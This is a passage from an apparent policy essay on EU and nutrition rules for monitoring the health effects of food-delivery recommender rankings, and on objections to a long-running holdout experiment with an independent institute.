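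The EU may soon add rules on addictive design. The term appears in the operative provisions of EU legislative texts for the first time in two recent proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, would let users switch off features likely to encourage compulsive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026, *The Digital Fairness Act*). Comparing people who switch these features off with people who don't would not measure harm, because the two groups will differ in other ways.

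The EU's AI Act requires monitoring after release, but mostly not of recommenders. Mengesha and colleagues explain that its monitoring and incident-reporting duties cover "high-risk" systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and policing, but not recommending videos or meals. The European Parliament had wanted to add the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but the final text left them out. A delivery company's system for assigning jobs to couriers may count as high-risk, but its restaurant ranking does not. The Act also bans certain manipulative and exploitative uses of AI, and its preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, but the ban does not require companies to measure anything.

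The Digital Services Act's monitoring duties largely don't apply to delivery apps either. At the start of 2026, the Commission's list of very large platforms included no food-delivery app. As ordinary platforms, the apps have to explain the main criteria behind their rankings, but not assess the effects on health. The Digital Fairness Act would cover any trader that targets EU consumers, which seems to include delivery apps. It is less clear whether a restaurant ranking encourages "compulsive use".

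Nutrition law has a similar gap. Gupta and colleagues explain that most rules apply to the restaurant and not to the platform that displays its menu. In the United States, for example, the duty to show calories on online menus falls on chains with at least 20 outlets. Gupta and colleagues propose requiring delivery platforms to report how much food promotion their customers see and how much unhealthy food they sell. This would provide regular data on exposure and orders, but not on weight.

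### Objections and replies

Holdouts raise ethical problems whichever ranking is better. If the personalised ranking is healthier, 50,000 people miss the benefit for 30 months. If it is less healthy, the company leaves almost 5 million people on it while it collects evidence. But without the holdout, all 5 million would get the personalised ranking and nobody would find out which ranking was healthier. The people in the holdout also just stay on the ranking they already had.

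The ethical problem becomes harder once there are signs of harm, because waiting for the weight results would give a clearer answer but expose more people. The plan therefore requires changing the ranking as soon as a second test confirms a large effect on orders. The final weight comparison then measures the effect of the corrected personalised ranking, which may be smaller than that of the original. Experiments are also harder to defend when they give people a version the company has reason to think is worse, as Facebook did when it removed its quality filters for some users.

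Linking delivery histories to health data threatens privacy. A delivery history can reveal someone's religion, illnesses and whether they live alone, and adding their weight makes a leak more damaging. The plan limits this risk by linking records only for the 10,000 people who agree, and by keeping their health data at the institute. However, these volunteers may react differently from customers who would never share their weight. Random assignment within the panel gives a fair comparison of the rankings for volunteers, but the result may not apply to everyone else.

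A company may also game the metric, as in the earlier example of small portions. This is why the final decision depends on weight, which the ranking model never receives. A dishonest company could also show salads only to panel members, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions during tests. To prevent this, the institute can keep the panel's membership secret and do the data linkage itself. It can also check whether panel members' orders differ from those of similar customers given the same ranking.

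The most serious objection is that the company still runs the system, so it could quietly change what the holdout sees or stop the experiment when the results look bad. Automated accounts and screenshots from panel members can reveal some changes, and published triggers make it harder for the company to abandon a study unnoticed. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality, so a regulator might collect the funds from companies and choose the institute itself.

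Even so, outsiders can't create a holdout without the company's cooperation. The Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data, but no power to order an experiment. The Act lists testing recommenders among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks, so the Commission could press TikTok to run a long holdout. The Commission has no comparable power over a delivery app too small to be designated a very large platform.
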